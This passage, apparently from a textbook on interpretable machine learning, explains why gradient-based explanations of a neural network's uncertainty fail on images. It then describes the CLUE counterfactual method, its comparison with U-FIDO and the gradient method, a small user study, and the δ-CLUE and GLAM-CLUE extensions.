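The method gives one number per feature instead of a curve, so it doesn't show where in the feature's range the uncertainty rises. Depeweg and colleagues note that it also considers each feature in isolation. At a row where the uncertainty peaks, all the slopes are zero, even though such rows most need explaining.

On images, the method fails more visibly. Antorán Cabiscol took a handwritten digit that a network classified with high uncertainty and changed all its pixels slightly in the direction that reduced the aleatoric uncertainty fastest. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell from 0.856 to 0.125, but the digit became noisy instead of clearer. Averaged over the test images, the map of sensitive pixels resembled white noise. With 784 pixels, the direction of steepest descent almost always leads to unrealistic patterns that are unlike the network's training data but that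 it happens to classify with low uncertainty. The same kind of extrapolation can spoil a partial dependence plot.

### Changing an input until the model is sure

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, avoid the noise by searching among realistic images. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for the smallest change to an input that would make the network sure of its prediction. It starts from the input's latent numbers in a variational autoencoder and adjusts them step by step to minimize

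uncertainty of the decoded input + λ × distance from the original input,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute changes and λ sets how much a change counts. A backward pass through the network and the decoder gives the direction of each step. The difference between the original and the result shows which parts of the input made the network unsure. For an ambiguous digit, the result might be the same digit with its lower half redrawn.

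CLUE's search takes at most 35 steps of 50 passes each. Excluding the decoder, this is less work than 10,000 evaluations, while the sampled ICE curves for all 784 pixels take 784,000. However, CLUE gives only a single changed input, not the response over a whole range.

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with a one-step version of the gradient method and with U-FIDO, which replaces some features with likely values from a generative model. They used artificial data from a known process, so they could check how much of the true uncertainty each explanation removed and how far it moved the input. They combined these two measures into a score from 0 (best) to 1. On the digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.38 and 0.50 for U-FIDO and 0.66 and 0.68 for the gradient method. U-FIDO did better than CLUE on a data set with only four features, so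 searching the latent space seems to help most when the inputs have many dimensions.

They also tested whether people learn anything from the explanations. Participants saw a case about which the network was unsure and a similar case about which it was sure, and then predicted whether it would be sure about a third. Four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions each. The groups differed in how the researchers had chosen the case with the sure prediction:

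| Source of the case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| Gradient method | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned almost nothing from the gradient method, and a random case helped them more. CLUE's 20-point lead is large even for groups of ten. But the questions came from two tabular datasets, with four and seven features, so the study provides little evidence about images, where CLUE saves the most computation. The study tested whether people could predict the network's uncertainty, but it did not test whether they made better decisions with it.

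CLUE depends on its autoencoder, as a latent-dimension plot does. When Antorán and colleagues used small autoencoders, encoding and decoding a digit was enough to make the network much surer of it. Some of the changes in the explanations then reflected details the autoencoder couldn't reproduce rather than the network's uncertainty. Larger autoencoders gave smaller and more relevant changes.

The same input can have many explanations. δ-CLUE, an extension of CLUE, collects all those within a certain distance in the latent space, but *Diverse and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* reports that many of them are nearly the same and proposes a search for distinct ones. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) introduces GLAM-CLUE, which learns general mappings from uncertain to certain inputs instead of searching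 for each input separately. This saves evaluations when there are thousands of uncertain inputs, but a general mapping can miss what is unusual about any one of them.
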